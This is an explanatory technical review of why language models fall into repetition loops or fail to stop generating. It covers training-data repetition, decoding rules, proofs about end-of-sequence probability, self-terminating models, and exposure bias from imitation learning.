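Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) argued in *Repetition In Repetition Out* that the more basic cause was repetition in the training data. They meant ordinary reuse of words and short phrases, which good writing needs. They sorted each of five datasets by how often its texts reused two-word sequences, divided it into six parts of equal length, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Within each dataset, models trained on more repetitive text generated more repetitive text under greedy decoding. The generated text contained more than ten times as much repetition as the training text.

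Sorting texts by repetition may also sort them by subject or style, so Li and colleagues ran a more controlled test that kept all the text but stopped the model from using some of the repetition. When a phrase occurred more than once in a training text, their method, repetition dropout, sometimes hid its occurrences from the network's attention while the model learned to predict other words. In the main experiments, it did this 60 per cent of the time, choosing separately in each layer. The method did not hide any phrases during generation.

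On Wikitext-103, repetition dropout cut the share of two-word sequences that were duplicates from 47.05 to 9.78 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent in human text. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen words cut it only to 38.33 per cent, so most of the effect came from hiding repeats. Results were similar on two other datasets.

The change also made the model worse at predicting human text, raising perplexity from 21.98 to 28.26. To find out how the model had used repetition, Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated word pairs. About half were grammatical, and roughly a quarter concerned the subject of the text. Hiding the earlier occurrences of the subject-related pairs clearly lowered the probability of the later ones, while hiding those of the other pairs made little difference.

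To imitate human writing well, a model must sometimes copy from earlier text. For example, an article that names a crater once will probably name it again, and the model should predict this. But the same ability also makes the model more likely to repeat sentences that no human writer would repeat.

### Model size and instruction tuning

Li and colleagues also tested Holtzman and colleagues' prediction about larger models, using greedy decoding with OPT, a family of models from Meta that differ mainly in size. Repetition fell sharply as the models grew to 6.7 billion parameters, then much more slowly. The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, still repeated itself often.

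GPT-3's base model also looped under greedy decoding. In *Improving Open-Ended Text Generation via Adaptive Decoding* (2024), which lists the model at 175 billion parameters, Zhu, Hao and colleagues prompted it with two short sentences about Barack Obama's birth. The output gave his date of birth, repeated that he was born in Honolulu, repeated the date, and started the same sentence once more. This is a single example, and the prompt had already used the words "was born in" twice.

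By 2023, assistants such as ChatGPT rarely looped. One possible reason was instruction tuning, which trains a base model on example requests and answers. Li and colleagues tested this explanation on Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They compared Alpaca, an existing set of instructions and answers, with a set of instructions they built from Wikitext-103.

| Tuning data | Duplicate two-word sequences in the tuning data | In the generated text |
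|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.79% |
| Alpaca | 5.54% | 15.08% |
| Alpaca and Wikipedia-based set | 9.67% | 41.63% |
| Wikipedia-based set | 10.31% | 54.10% |

Instruction tuning on the Wikipedia-based dataset increased repetition, so instruction tuning does not reduce repetition by itself. Li and colleagues suggested that it helps when its examples contain little repetition. The results fit that explanation, but the two datasets also differ in subject and style, and the experiment did not separate the effects of those differences from the effect of repetition.

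### Learning to repeat first

*Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation* (Guan and Huang, 2023) argues that models learn simple repetition before anything more complex. Guan and Huang trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on 1,000 passages and checked its top predictions as it learned. Early in training, about 90 per cent of these predictions were words that had already appeared in the passage. The model predicted new words more often later.

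Developers usually stop training when the model's predictions on unseen text stop improving. In this experiment, that happened after about 1,500 steps, when the model still predicted far more repeats than human text contained. With further training, repetition approached the human level, but the model had begun to memorise its 1,000 training passages and wrote incoherent continuations of new ones.

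Guan and Huang's figure for the model early in training could reflect a preference for common words rather than copying. A model that has learned only which words are common might predict "the" at every position. Since nearly every passage already contains "the", almost all of these predictions would count as repeats under this measure.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence about what models learn from their data. Guan and Huang trained three models on 20,000 examples each and counted how often greedy decoding led to a loop. The model trained on ordinary Wikipedia text looped in 60.42 per cent of outputs. The model trained on examples made of 30 unrelated sentences looped in 96.04 per cent. The rate fell to 1.67 per cent for the third model, whose training examples had neighbouring sentences that were unrelated and also shared almost no words.

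Guan and Huang explained that the model trained on unrelated sentences learned to avoid repetition only within a sentence, but could still learn to repeat words from earlier sentences. In their account, the model trained on text whose neighbouring sentences shared almost no words had little chance to learn either to repeat words across sentences or to avoid doing so. The result also supports Li and colleagues, because the unrelated sentences reused recent words about two and a half times as often as ordinary text did.

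Self-contrastive training aims to reduce repetition by using an early copy of the model as an example of what to avoid. Wherever the correct word is new to the text but the early copy predicts a repeat, training multiplies the early copy's scores by 4 and adds them to the new model's scores. If the early copy scores the repeat 3 points above the correct word, the new model must score the correct word more than 12 points above the repeat to rank it higher in the combined scores. Generation uses only the new model, whose scores still favour new words.

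Under greedy decoding on Wikitext-103, the share of words that had already appeared in the previous 16 words fell from 41.23 to 23.29 per cent, close to the 17.38 per cent in human text. Over the previous 128 words, it fell from 83.28 to 62.46 per cent, still well above the human 46.29 per cent. The model could still loop, which Guan and Huang attributed to small models' difficulty in using distant context. Later work on reasoning models also attributed loops to learning errors.

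### Which explanations compete

Li and colleagues argued that the earlier fixes all work by penalising repetition in the training data. They ran several of these fixes in their own setup, including ScaleGrad, a method related to unlikelihood training that favours words that have not yet appeared in the text. They generated all text with greedy decoding on Wikitext-103.

| Training | Duplicate four-word sequences | Perplexity on human text |
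|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 32.64% | 21.98 |
| Rebalanced encoding | 28.35% | – |
| DITTO | 28.34% | – |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 22.88% | 21.93 |
| ScaleGrad | 4.44% | 24.72 |
| Repetition dropout | 2.14% | 28.26 |
| Human text | 0.28% | – |

DITTO reduced repetition much less here than in Xu and colleagues' experiments, where it halved duplicate four-word sequences, so its benefit seems to depend on the setup.

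To test their argument, Li and colleagues restricted the earlier fixes to repeated words. For rebalanced encoding, merging only the high-inflow pairs that were also repeated reduced duplicate two-word sequences from 47.05 to 43.62 per cent, close to the 41.91 per cent from merging all high-inflow pairs. Merging the same number of randomly chosen high-inflow pairs raised the figure to 52.41 per cent. These results support their interpretation of rebalanced encoding.

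The ScaleGrad test supports it less well. The full method reduced duplicate two-word sequences to 12.49 per cent. Restricting the method to repeated words gave 17.53 per cent, and restricting it to an equally large random selection of earlier words gave 22.97 per cent. The random selection still achieved about 70 per cent of the full reduction, so much of ScaleGrad's effect doesn't depend on picking out the repeated words.

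The Markov account conflicts with self-reinforcement, but the other explanations are largely compatible. Human text reuses words, and maximum-likelihood training rewards a model for predicting that reuse, which the model may learn to do early. Each time the model copies text, it becomes more likely to copy again, and greedy decoding keeps choosing the most likely token. Weakening any part of this process can reduce loops, which would explain why different fixes all had some effect.

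As with GPT-2, repetition depends heavily on the decoding rule. In Xu and colleagues' model without a training fix, 44.2 per cent of four-word sequences were duplicates under greedy decoding, but only 1.4 per cent were under nucleus sampling at *p* = 0.9. The rate in human text was 1.1 per cent. The full version of unlikelihood training lowered the nucleus sampling rate to 0.08 per cent, well below the human rate.

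Researchers also disagree about how much the data can explain. Vera Zúñiga compared models of similar size trained on the same public text collection, the Pile. In the two-token test, Pythia-160M ended up repeating a single token from 43 per cent of the random starting points, while GPT-Neo-125M did so from 5 per cent. Larger models from the two families differed in the same way, so some other aspect of their design or training must matter. Zúñiga acknowledges that comparing finished models can't refute an experiment that changed the training itself. The test also used no prompt, and adding nine tokens of context can change the result.

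### Entering a loop and staying in it

*FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguished a model's risk of entering a loop from its risk of staying in one, since either can be high while the other is low. The paper studied pruning, which removes parts of a model so that it needs fewer resources to run. It counted an output as a loop when one repeated phrase made up a large share of the text. With an unpruned Llama model, 26.6 per cent of outputs were loops under greedy decoding and 5.9 per cent under nucleus sampling. Pruning and then retraining the model raised the greedy figure to about 63 per cent.

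They then went back to the point where each loop began, changed the first two tokens by choosing between the model's two most probable candidates, and let the same model continue. Loops fell from 26.6 to 10.8 per cent of outputs under greedy decoding and from 5.9 to 0.7 per cent under sampling. Since the model had not changed, this shows that many loops depend on one or two close choices. A system could not use this method while writing, because it would need to see the text that follows to find where a loop starts.

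Lee and colleagues described the two risks with a formula:

P(loop fills the text) ≤ P(entering a loop) × ρ^ℓ

Here ρ is the highest probability at any point in the loop that the next token continues it, and ℓ is the number of steps the loop must last to fill the text. Halving the chance of entering a loop halves the limit. If ℓ is 50, lowering ρ from 0.99 to 0.95 reduces the limit to about an eighth, because 0.99⁵⁰ is 0.61 and 0.95⁵⁰ is 0.08. The formula doesn't hold strictly, since a text that leaves one loop can enter another, but it shows why small changes in the chance of escape have a large effect.

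Under nucleus sampling, the model can leave a loop only by choosing an alternative token that survives truncation. Suppose that *p* = 0.9, the looping token has probability 0.85, and the next most likely token has probability 0.06. Both survive, and the loop continues with probability 0.85/0.91, or about 93 per cent. If another repetition raises the looping token's probability to 0.91, only that token survives and the loop is certain to continue. Self-reinforcement can therefore trap the model in a loop that it would otherwise eventually leave.

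Temperature also affects how long loops last. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports self-reinforcement in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and measures how likely a loop is to last until the end of a 320-token window. The median probability was 0.89 in both models at temperature 0.31, but only 0.06 in GPT-2 small and 0.015 in Pythia-160M at 0.75. Larger Pythia models, up to 1 billion parameters, formed deeper loops. Larger models may therefore enter loops less often, as the OPT results suggest, but be less likely to leave them.

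Lee and colleagues designed two training methods for pruned models. FOCUS modifies distillation, which trains a smaller student model to match the probabilities of a larger teacher, here the unpruned model. It gives more weight to tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability, so that the student assigns less probability to tokens the teacher rates as unlikely. RePAIR collects loops generated by the pruned model and uses the unpruned model to generate a different continuation from just before each loop began. Training then raises the probability of the new continuation relative to the loop.

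In one experiment, researchers pruned Llama-3.1-8B by 25 per cent and generated 100 tokens per prompt with nucleus sampling. After ordinary distillation, 7.3 per cent of outputs were loops. Adding unlikelihood training lowered this to 5.4 per cent, and adding DITTO lowered it to 5.3 per cent. FOCUS alone lowered it to 1.7 per cent. Using both new methods, FOCUS and RePAIR, lowered it to 0.6 per cent but raised perplexity from 21.69 to 23.12. When another language model judged pairs of outputs, FOCUS and ordinary distillation each won 40.1 per cent of comparisons, despite the large difference in loops.

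## 2020–2024: proofs about when generation must end

Researchers also studied mathematically whether generation is certain to end for a given model and decoding rule. This depends on how the model computes the probability of EOS and on whether the decoding rule keeps EOS among the tokens it can select.

### Models that can run forever

A model is consistent if, under pure sampling, infinite texts have a total probability of zero. Infinite texts may still be possible in principle, just as a fair coin tossed until it lands tails could land heads forever, though the probability of that is zero.

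The idea dates back to at least 1973, when Booth and Thompson gave conditions for the consistency of probabilistic grammars, which build sentences by replacing symbols at random. Suppose a grammar replaces a symbol with two copies of itself with probability 0.6 and with a word with probability 0.4. Let *x* be the probability that one symbol eventually turns completely into words. If the symbol is replaced with two copies, both must finish, so *x* = 0.4 + 0.6*x*². The correct solution is the smaller one, two-thirds, so a third of attempts never produce a finished sentence.

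Fitting a simple model to finished texts usually rules out endless generation. In *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) note in their review of earlier results that grammars trained on a finite collection of text with standard methods are always consistent, meaning that they stop with probability 1. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) report in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* that the same holds for maximum-likelihood models that predict each word from a fixed number of previous words. The argument that a model fitted to texts that end will also end is therefore correct for these models under pure sampling.

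Not all neural networks have this property. A recurrent network reads text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a list of numbers called the hidden state. Chen and colleagues constructed a recurrent network in which EOS is possible at every step, but its probability falls from 12 per cent at the first step to 1.8 per cent at the second and 0.25 per cent at the third. The probability falls so quickly that fewer than 15 per cent of texts ever end.

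They also proved that no general procedure can determine whether a network of this type is consistent. In their example, the probability of EOS keeps falling only while a kind of switch inside the network stays off. If the switch turns on, EOS eventually scores higher than the only other token. Other parts of such a network can run any computer program and turn the switch on when the program halts. A general test for consistency could therefore determine whether any given program halts, and Alan Turing proved that no such test exists.

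Du and colleagues call a consistent model tight, and give a condition for tightness that builds on work by Meister and colleagues. The condition uses the average probability of EOS at each step, taken over all texts that have not yet ended and weighted by how likely each one is. The model is tight if and only if these averages add up to infinity over all steps or one of them equals 1.

| Probability of EOS at step *t* | Texts that eventually end |
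|---|---|
| 1/(e^(2*t*) + 1), from Chen and colleagues | Under 15% |
| 1/(e^(*t*−1) + 1) | About 70% |
| 1/(*t* + 1) | 100% |
| 0.1 at even steps, 0 at odd steps | 100% |

The last three examples come from Du and colleagues. In the third, EOS becomes less and less likely, but slowly enough that every text ends. The fourth shows that EOS doesn't have to be possible at every step.

### A lower limit on the probability of EOS

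The proof of consistency is short when the probability of EOS never falls below some fixed positive number ξ, whatever the text so far. At each step, the chance of continuing is then at most 1 − ξ, so

P(still running after *t* steps) ≤ (1 − ξ)^*t*

This upper bound shrinks to zero as *t* grows. If ξ is 0.001, at most about 0.7 per cent of texts are still unfinished after 5,000 steps.

In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) showed that a recurrent network always gives EOS at least some minimum probability if the numbers in its hidden state stay within a fixed range. The network computes every token's score from the hidden state, so the scores also stay within a fixed range, and softmax then keeps the probability of EOS above the minimum. Tanh networks and LSTMs, two common types of recurrent network, meet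 this condition because they keep every number in the hidden state between −1 and 1. Chen and colleagues' example does not meet it, because some of its numbers grow with every token.

GPT-2 and most later language models are transformers, which use attention over the previous tokens instead of a single running summary. Du and colleagues proved that every transformer with a fixed number of layers is tight. Attention takes weighted averages, and an average always lies within the range of its inputs, however many there are. The other steps in each layer are continuous functions, which produce bounded outputs from a closed and bounded set of inputs. The scores therefore stay within fixed limits for texts of any length, so the probability of EOS never falls below a fixed positive minimum. The proof relies on softmax, so it doesn't cover models that can give tokens a probability of exactly zero.

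This guarantee holds for any values of the transformer's parameters, so it does not depend on the model having learned to imitate human text. Under pure sampling, generation from an untrained network with random parameters is also certain to end.

### A perfect copy that never stops

Most systems do not use pure sampling, and other decoding rules can remove the guarantee even for a perfect model. For example, a group of people might write texts containing only the word "ha". At every step, including the first, a writer stops with probability 0.4 and otherwise adds another "ha". A perfect model of these writers gives EOS a probability of 0.4 at every step.

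| Decoding rule | Chance of stopping at each step | Average length, counting EOS |
|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 40% | 2.5 tokens |
| Temperature 0.5 | 30.8% | 3.25 tokens |
| Temperature 0.1 | 1.7% | About 59 tokens |
| Top-p, p = 0.7 | 40% | 2.5 tokens |
| Top-p, p = 0.5 | 0 | Never ends |
| Greedy | 0 | Never ends |

Greedy decoding and top-p sampling at 0.5 both leave "ha" as the only choice. A low temperature makes texts longer but can't prevent them from ending.

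The model in this example makes no errors, so more data or a larger network would not help. Du and colleagues mention a similar case in an appendix. Their model begins with the letter *a*. After each *a*, it writes another *a* with probability 0.7, switches to *b* with probability 0.2 and stops with probability 0.1. After each *b*, it writes another *b* with probability 0.9 and stops with probability 0.1. Every sampled text ends, but greedy decoding writes *a* forever.

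The example disproves the claim that accurate imitation guarantees stopping. It doesn't show how often real systems fail, because most real texts have an obvious end, where even greedy decoding is likely to stop.

Searching for the most probable whole text can also fail when the model is perfect. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that a few bad examples in the training data are enough to cause this. For instance, if one reference translation in a thousand is blank by mistake, and each sentence has thousands of good translations, a perfect model may assign the blank a higher probability than any of them. They found that the most probable output of a given length was more fluent and relevant than the most probable output overall. In LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, several kinds of degenerate output were still the most probable.

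### Decoding rules that exclude EOS

Welleck and colleagues call a decoding rule incomplete if it always excludes at least one token in the vocabulary. Greedy decoding, beam search and top-k sampling are incomplete, and so is nucleus sampling when its threshold is low enough. They proved that for any incomplete rule there is a consistent model from which the rule never produces a finished text.

The proof constructs a tanh network whose hidden state has two parts, one containing only positive numbers and the other recording which tokens have appeared. The network scores ordinary tokens by multiplying the first part by positive weights, and scores EOS by multiplying it by negative weights. Every ordinary token therefore has a positive score and EOS has a negative one, so EOS ranks last at every step. A decoding rule that drops only the lowest-ranked token will never choose EOS. Pure sampling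 from the same network is still certain to end, because the hidden state stays within a fixed range, which keeps the probability of EOS above a fixed positive minimum.

The theorem shows that such a network exists, but training might never produce one. To test whether trained networks also fail to stop, Welleck and colleagues trained tanh networks and LSTMs on about 83,000 sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. The sentences averaged 28 tokens, and each ended with EOS. The researchers then had the networks continue the first 10 tokens of about 10,000 unseen sentences. They counted a continuation as non-terminating if it reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sentence, and averaged the results over 10 training runs.

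| Decoding rule | Non-termination, tanh network | Non-termination, LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Pure sampling | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Greedy | 12.35% | 1.53% |
| Beam search, width 2 | 1.38% | 0.07% |
| Beam search, width 4 | 0.25% | 0.00% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.2 | 0.06% | 0.13% |

The networks had learned to give EOS enough probability for every pure sample to stop, yet greedy decoding from the same networks often ran to the limit. The tanh figure varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Choosing at random between the two most probable tokens removed nearly all the failures. With this method, EOS can be chosen even when it ranks second, and the random choices can also break a loop.

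GPT-2 failed more often on a stricter test. Welleck and colleagues fine-tuned the 117-million-parameter version on Wikipedia text and used greedy decoding to continue passages from their first 10 tokens. About 38 per cent of the continuations reached the 500-token limit. Some might have ended later, but few of the real passages were close to that long.

### When a loop is certain to last forever

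Under greedy decoding, a long enough loop proves that generation will never end, though a long output alone does not. Models read only a limited number of recent tokens, called the context window. In *Non-Halting Queries*, Hammouri, Derya and Sunar (2024) considered a model that drops the oldest token from a full window each time it writes a new one. They proved that a loop will continue forever if it lasts for another full window of tokens after its first round.

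An eight-token window and a loop of A, B and C show why. Once the loop fills the window, the input is "A B C A B C A B" and the model outputs C. The input is then "B C A B C A B C" and the model outputs A. The next input is "C A B C A B C A" and the model outputs B, so the window contains "A B C A B C A B" again. Greedy decoding always gives the same output for the same input, so the model repeats C, A and B indefinitely and never outputs EOS.

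Conversely, a greedy text that never ends must eventually repeat a full window and start to loop, just as a greedy Markov model must eventually reuse a word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,024, there are more than 10^4,800 possible windows, so a model could generate new text far beyond any practical limit before it began to loop.

Hammouri and colleagues tested the base version of Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. When prompted with three copies of "John", it immediately began to repeat the name without stopping. Two copies of a meaningless three-token string were enough to cause a loop, and almost any repeated token or group of unrelated tokens had the same effect. The researchers chose these prompts to cause loops, so the tests show how little repetition a base model needs but not how often ordinary prompts lead to the same result. Writing one more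 "John" after three copies may also be reasonable imitation of human text, but repeating it thousands of times is not, because no human writer would do that.

The theorem is consistent with Du and colleagues' proof that transformers are tight. Under pure sampling, EOS keeps a minimum probability even during a loop, so Llama-3-8B would eventually stop. Hammouri and colleagues' proof requires deterministic decoding. Nucleus sampling can meet this condition when the repeating token's probability exceeds the threshold at every step, a case called a lock.

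### Keeping EOS available

The failures occur when the decoding rule excludes EOS, so Welleck and colleagues first proposed changing top-k and nucleus sampling to keep EOS in the set at every step, however low it ranks. Rescaling the probabilities of the tokens that are kept can only raise the chance of EOS, so that chance never falls below the model's own minimum, and the simple proof with (1 − ξ)^*t* applies again. In the "ha" example, top-p sampling at 0.5 would again stop with probability 0.4 at each step.

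In the WikiText-2 networks, with nucleus sampling at *p* = 0.2, the change reduced non-termination from 0.13 to 0.01 per cent in the LSTM but only from 0.06 to 0.04 per cent in the tanh network. Welleck and colleagues attributed the remaining cases to the 1,500-token limit, since a text that is certain to end can still be longer than that.

This remedy doesn't prevent loops, because it leaves the relative probabilities of the other tokens unchanged. It also can't help with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

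### Making EOS the most probable token

Welleck and colleagues' second remedy, the self-terminating model, changes the model so that EOS eventually ranks first. At each step *t*, the network produces a number *s*ₜ between 0 and 1 − ε, where ε is a small positive constant chosen before training. The probability of EOS is

P(EOS at step *t*) = 1 − *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₜ

Softmax divides the remaining probability among the other tokens. Since every factor is at most 1 − ε, the probability of EOS is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^*t*. Once that probability passes one half, EOS is more probable than all the other tokens combined, so greedy decoding must select it. With ε = 0.001, this happens within about 693 tokens. Beam search is also certain to end.

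| ε | Latest end under greedy decoding | Non-termination, tanh network | Perplexity, tanh network | Perplexity, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | About 69 tokens | 0.00% | 229.09 | 219.71 |
| 0.001 | About 693 tokens | 0.00% | 191.63 | 186.04 |
| 0.0001 | About 6,931 tokens | 0.02% | 188.36 | 183.57 |
| Ordinary model | No limit | 12.35% | 186.44 | 178.19 |

A larger ε makes greedily decoded texts end sooner but makes the model worse at predicting human text. With the smallest ε, the guarantee takes effect long after the 1,500-token limit, but the tanh network nearly always stopped before reaching that limit. The change therefore affected ordinary behaviour as well as the worst case.

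Perplexity rose more with GPT-2, from 20.92 for the ordinary model to 27.25 at ε = 0.0025. At that setting, every continuation ended before the limit of 500 tokens, compared with 62 per cent for the ordinary model.

### Letting the probability of EOS fall again

In a self-terminating model, the probability of EOS can never go down. Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*, argue that this is wrong for human language, and give the example of two sentences, "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl". If both are equally common, the probability of EOS should be one half after "boy" and drop almost to zero after the comma. A self-terminating model has to keep it at one half or higher, so each of the five words after the comma gets a probability of at most one half. The probability of all five together is then at most one in 32, although in this example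 they always follow the comma.

Choi and colleagues let the probability of EOS move freely above a rising minimum:

P(EOS at step *t*) = *m*ₜ + λₜ × (1 − *m*ₜ), where *m*ₜ = 1 − (1 − ε)^*t*

The network outputs λₜ, a number between 0 and 1, at each step, so EOS can become likely after a full stop and unlikely again once a new sentence starts. Since the minimum EOS probability *m*ₜ still approaches 1, generation is certain to end with greedy decoding, beam search, top-k sampling or nucleus sampling.

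The new model predicted text better than the older self-terminating one. On WikiText-2 with ε = 0.00001, the new LSTM had a perplexity of 101.5, compared with 104.5 for the older design and 101.6 for an ordinary network. Choi and colleagues then tested GPT-2 on Wikipedia text with greedy decoding and counted the continuations that ran past 1,000 tokens. The last column of the table gives the minimum probability of EOS at 1,000 tokens, calculated from the formula.

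| Model | Perplexity | Continuations past 1,000 tokens | Minimum probability of EOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-2 | 20.72 | 27% | Close to 0 |
| ε = 0.00001 | 20.69 | 23% | 1.0% |
| ε = 0.00005 | 20.76 | 24% | 4.9% |
| ε = 0.0001 | 20.86 | 22% | 9.5% |
| ε = 0.0005 | 21.63 | 7% | 39.4% |

The setting with the best perplexity hardly reduced non-termination. The drop from 27 to 23 per cent is smaller than the variation between training runs, which had standard deviations of 8 to 10 percentage points. With ε = 0.00001, the guaranteed minimum doesn't pass one half until about 69,000 tokens, which is far too late to matter because this version of GPT-2 can handle only 1,024. Only the largest ε made a clear difference, and it made the model worse at predicting text.

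The older self-terminating design did worse than ordinary GPT-2 when ε was small. Under nucleus sampling at *p* = 0.2, 73 per cent of its continuations passed 1,000 tokens, compared with 25 per cent for ordinary GPT-2 and 21 per cent for the new design. Choi and colleagues suspect this is because the older design never lets the probability of EOS fall. Under that rule, a network that must allow long texts has to keep EOS unlikely from the start, even after a sentence that could have ended the text.

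With top-k sampling at *k* = 2 or *k* = 4, none of the three models produced a continuation longer than 1,000 tokens. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable decoding rule can avoid the problem without changing the model, but point out that their design guarantees that generation ends under all the common decoding rules.

### An end without a deadline

A generated text can be certain to end even though its average length is infinite. In an example from Du and colleagues, EOS has probability 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*, so the chance of still running after *t* steps is also 1/(*t* + 1). That chance falls to zero, so the text always ends, but the average length is the sum of these chances over all steps, which is infinite.

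The guarantee for transformers can be almost as weak. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and EOS can score at most 20 points below every other token, softmax gives EOS a minimum probability of about 4 in 100 trillion. If EOS stayed at that minimum, the average text would run for 24 trillion tokens, which would take about 7,700 years to generate at 100 tokens a second.

Raising the minimum EOS probability makes generation end sooner but also cuts off good answers. If EOS had a probability of at least 0.001 at every step, pure sampling would interrupt about 63 per cent of answers that needed 1,000 tokens. A token budget also guarantees an end, and it doesn't affect answers shorter than the budget.

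None of the proofs require the text to end in a sensible place, and a model that stopped after one word would satisfy them all. One of the self-terminating LSTM's continuations began with the death of the poet Du Fu's mother, repeated "the Order of" several times, and stopped after "the British Empire". To stop where an answer is complete, a model has to give EOS a high probability there and a low one elsewhere, which depends on how developers train it to use stop tokens.

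## 2010–2026: errors that build up when a model continues its own text

A model can imitate people almost perfectly at each step and still produce a long text very different from what people write, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Researchers who taught machines to drive and play games by imitation studied this problem before it became a concern in text generation.

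### Learning only from the expert's situations

Imitation learning trains a system on records of an expert doing a task. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the system learns to predict what the expert did in each recorded situation. A racing program can learn this way from a person's steering. But a good driver stays near the middle of the track, so the records contain few examples of how to get back from the edge. After a small steering error, the program reaches situations it has not learned to handle, where it is more likely to make another error.

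Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that these errors compound, and that the cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose that the program chooses wrongly with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and that a step costs at most 1. Over *T* steps,

cost of the program ≤ cost of the expert + *T*²ε

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal derivation. The program makes its first mistake at step *t* with probability ε(1 − ε)^(*t*−1). If it never recovers, it gets that step and every later one wrong, for a total of *T* − *t* + 1 mistakes. The table adds up these losses for ε = 0.001.

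| Steps | Average wrong steps if the program recovers at once | If it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the cost does grow this fast in some tasks, and cite a formula from a 2006 example in sequence prediction. The formula fits a simple case in which a sequence should repeat one of two symbols throughout, and a model copies the previous symbol but switches to the other one with probability 0.001. When the model reads a correct sequence, it makes one mistake in 1,000 predictions on average. When it continues its own output, one slip makes every later symbol wrong until a second slip undoes it, so an output of 1,000 symbols contains 284 wrong ones on average.

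Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects examples from situations the learner reaches itself. The learner first trains on the expert's records, then attempts the task, and the expert labels each situation it reached with the action the expert would have taken. The learner trains again on all the examples gathered so far, and the cycle repeats. The extra cost is then at most about *u* × *T* × ε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner reaches and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to length, but if one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, *u* can be as large as *T* and the advantage disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case, methods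 that query the expert do no better than behaviour cloning.

Applying DAgger to text would mean showing people a model's unfinished output and asking them what should come next. Someone who saw the same sentence three times in a row would write something else or stop. Ordinary documents seldom contain examples of this. For DITTO, Xu and colleagues created such situations artificially, but they used a formula to set the right response instead of asking a person.

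### Exposure bias and scheduled sampling

Maximum-likelihood training is a form of behaviour cloning in which the text so far is the situation and the next token is the action. The model learns to continue human text, but during generation it continues its own. Researchers use the term exposure bias for both this mismatch and the harm it may cause.

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed gradually getting the model used to its own output. At each position in a training text, the model draws a token, and with probability *p* this token replaces the human one in the text the model reads next (*Parallel Scheduled Sampling*, 2019). Training starts with mostly human tokens and moves towards mostly generated ones. Bengio and colleagues reported significant improvements on several tasks and used the method in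 their winning entry to a 2015 image captioning competition.

Unlike DAgger, scheduled sampling doesn't show the model what a person would write after the altered text. The target remains the next token of the original text. Suppose half of all texts are "good morning" and the other half are "thank you". With *p* = 1, the model draws its first word independently of the training text, so after "good" the target is "morning" half the time and "you" the other half. A model that learned this perfectly would write "good you" or "thank morning" in half of its texts. Even with *p* = 0.5, it would follow "good" with "you" a quarter of the time.

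The same problem affects endings, because the EOS target stays where the human text ended, even if the model's own words have left a sentence unfinished there. So although scheduled sampling can make a model more robust to its own output, it no longer trains the model to match human text exactly.

### How much damage exposure bias does

In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019, later retitled *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*), He, Zhang and colleagues asked whether the problem was serious enough to justify such remedies. If it is, a model should write much better after human text than after its own. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikitext-103 and gave it the first 20 words of an article, followed by 20 to 60 more words from either the article or the model. The model then wrote another 20 words by pure sampling.

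Paid raters scored the new words from 0 to 5 for quality and for consistency with what came before. Five people rated each of the 250 examples in each condition.

| Length of the preceding passage | Quality after human text | Quality after model text | Consistency after human text | Consistency after model text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 3.74 | 3.72 | 3.43 | 3.31 |
| 40 words | 3.37 | 3.33 | 3.75 | 3.63 |
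| 60 words | 3.61 | 3.59 | 3.93 | 3.80 |

When a model continued human text instead of its own, quality improved by about 1 per cent and consistency by about 3 per cent, and neither gap clearly grew with length. Differences on automatic measures were mostly 2 per cent or less, and at most 2.7 per cent, with similar results for passages of 80 and 100 words. When He and colleagues shuffled the words of the human passage, one of these measures fell by 6 to 10 per cent, but the damage faded as the model kept writing. They called this self-recovery and suggested that it stops errors from accumulating.

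They acknowledge that even a model that ignores the preceding text would pass the test, because its output would not depend on whether a person or a model wrote that text. The study also used only pure sampling and top-k sampling with *k* = 40, so it did not examine greedy decoding, where loops are common.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion with a different measure. They tested the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 and used a copy fine-tuned on Wikitext-103 as a substitute for human writers. At each step, they measured how far GPT-2's next-token distribution diverged from the fine-tuned copy's, first on human text and then on text that GPT-2 had generated. For the generated text, they used 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens and continued each to at most 512 tokens. "Excess error" in the table is the percentage by which the divergence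 on generated text exceeded that on human text.

| Decoding rule | Excess error | Duplicate four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 5 | 69.7% | 80.9% |
| Greedy | 61.0% | 89.9% |
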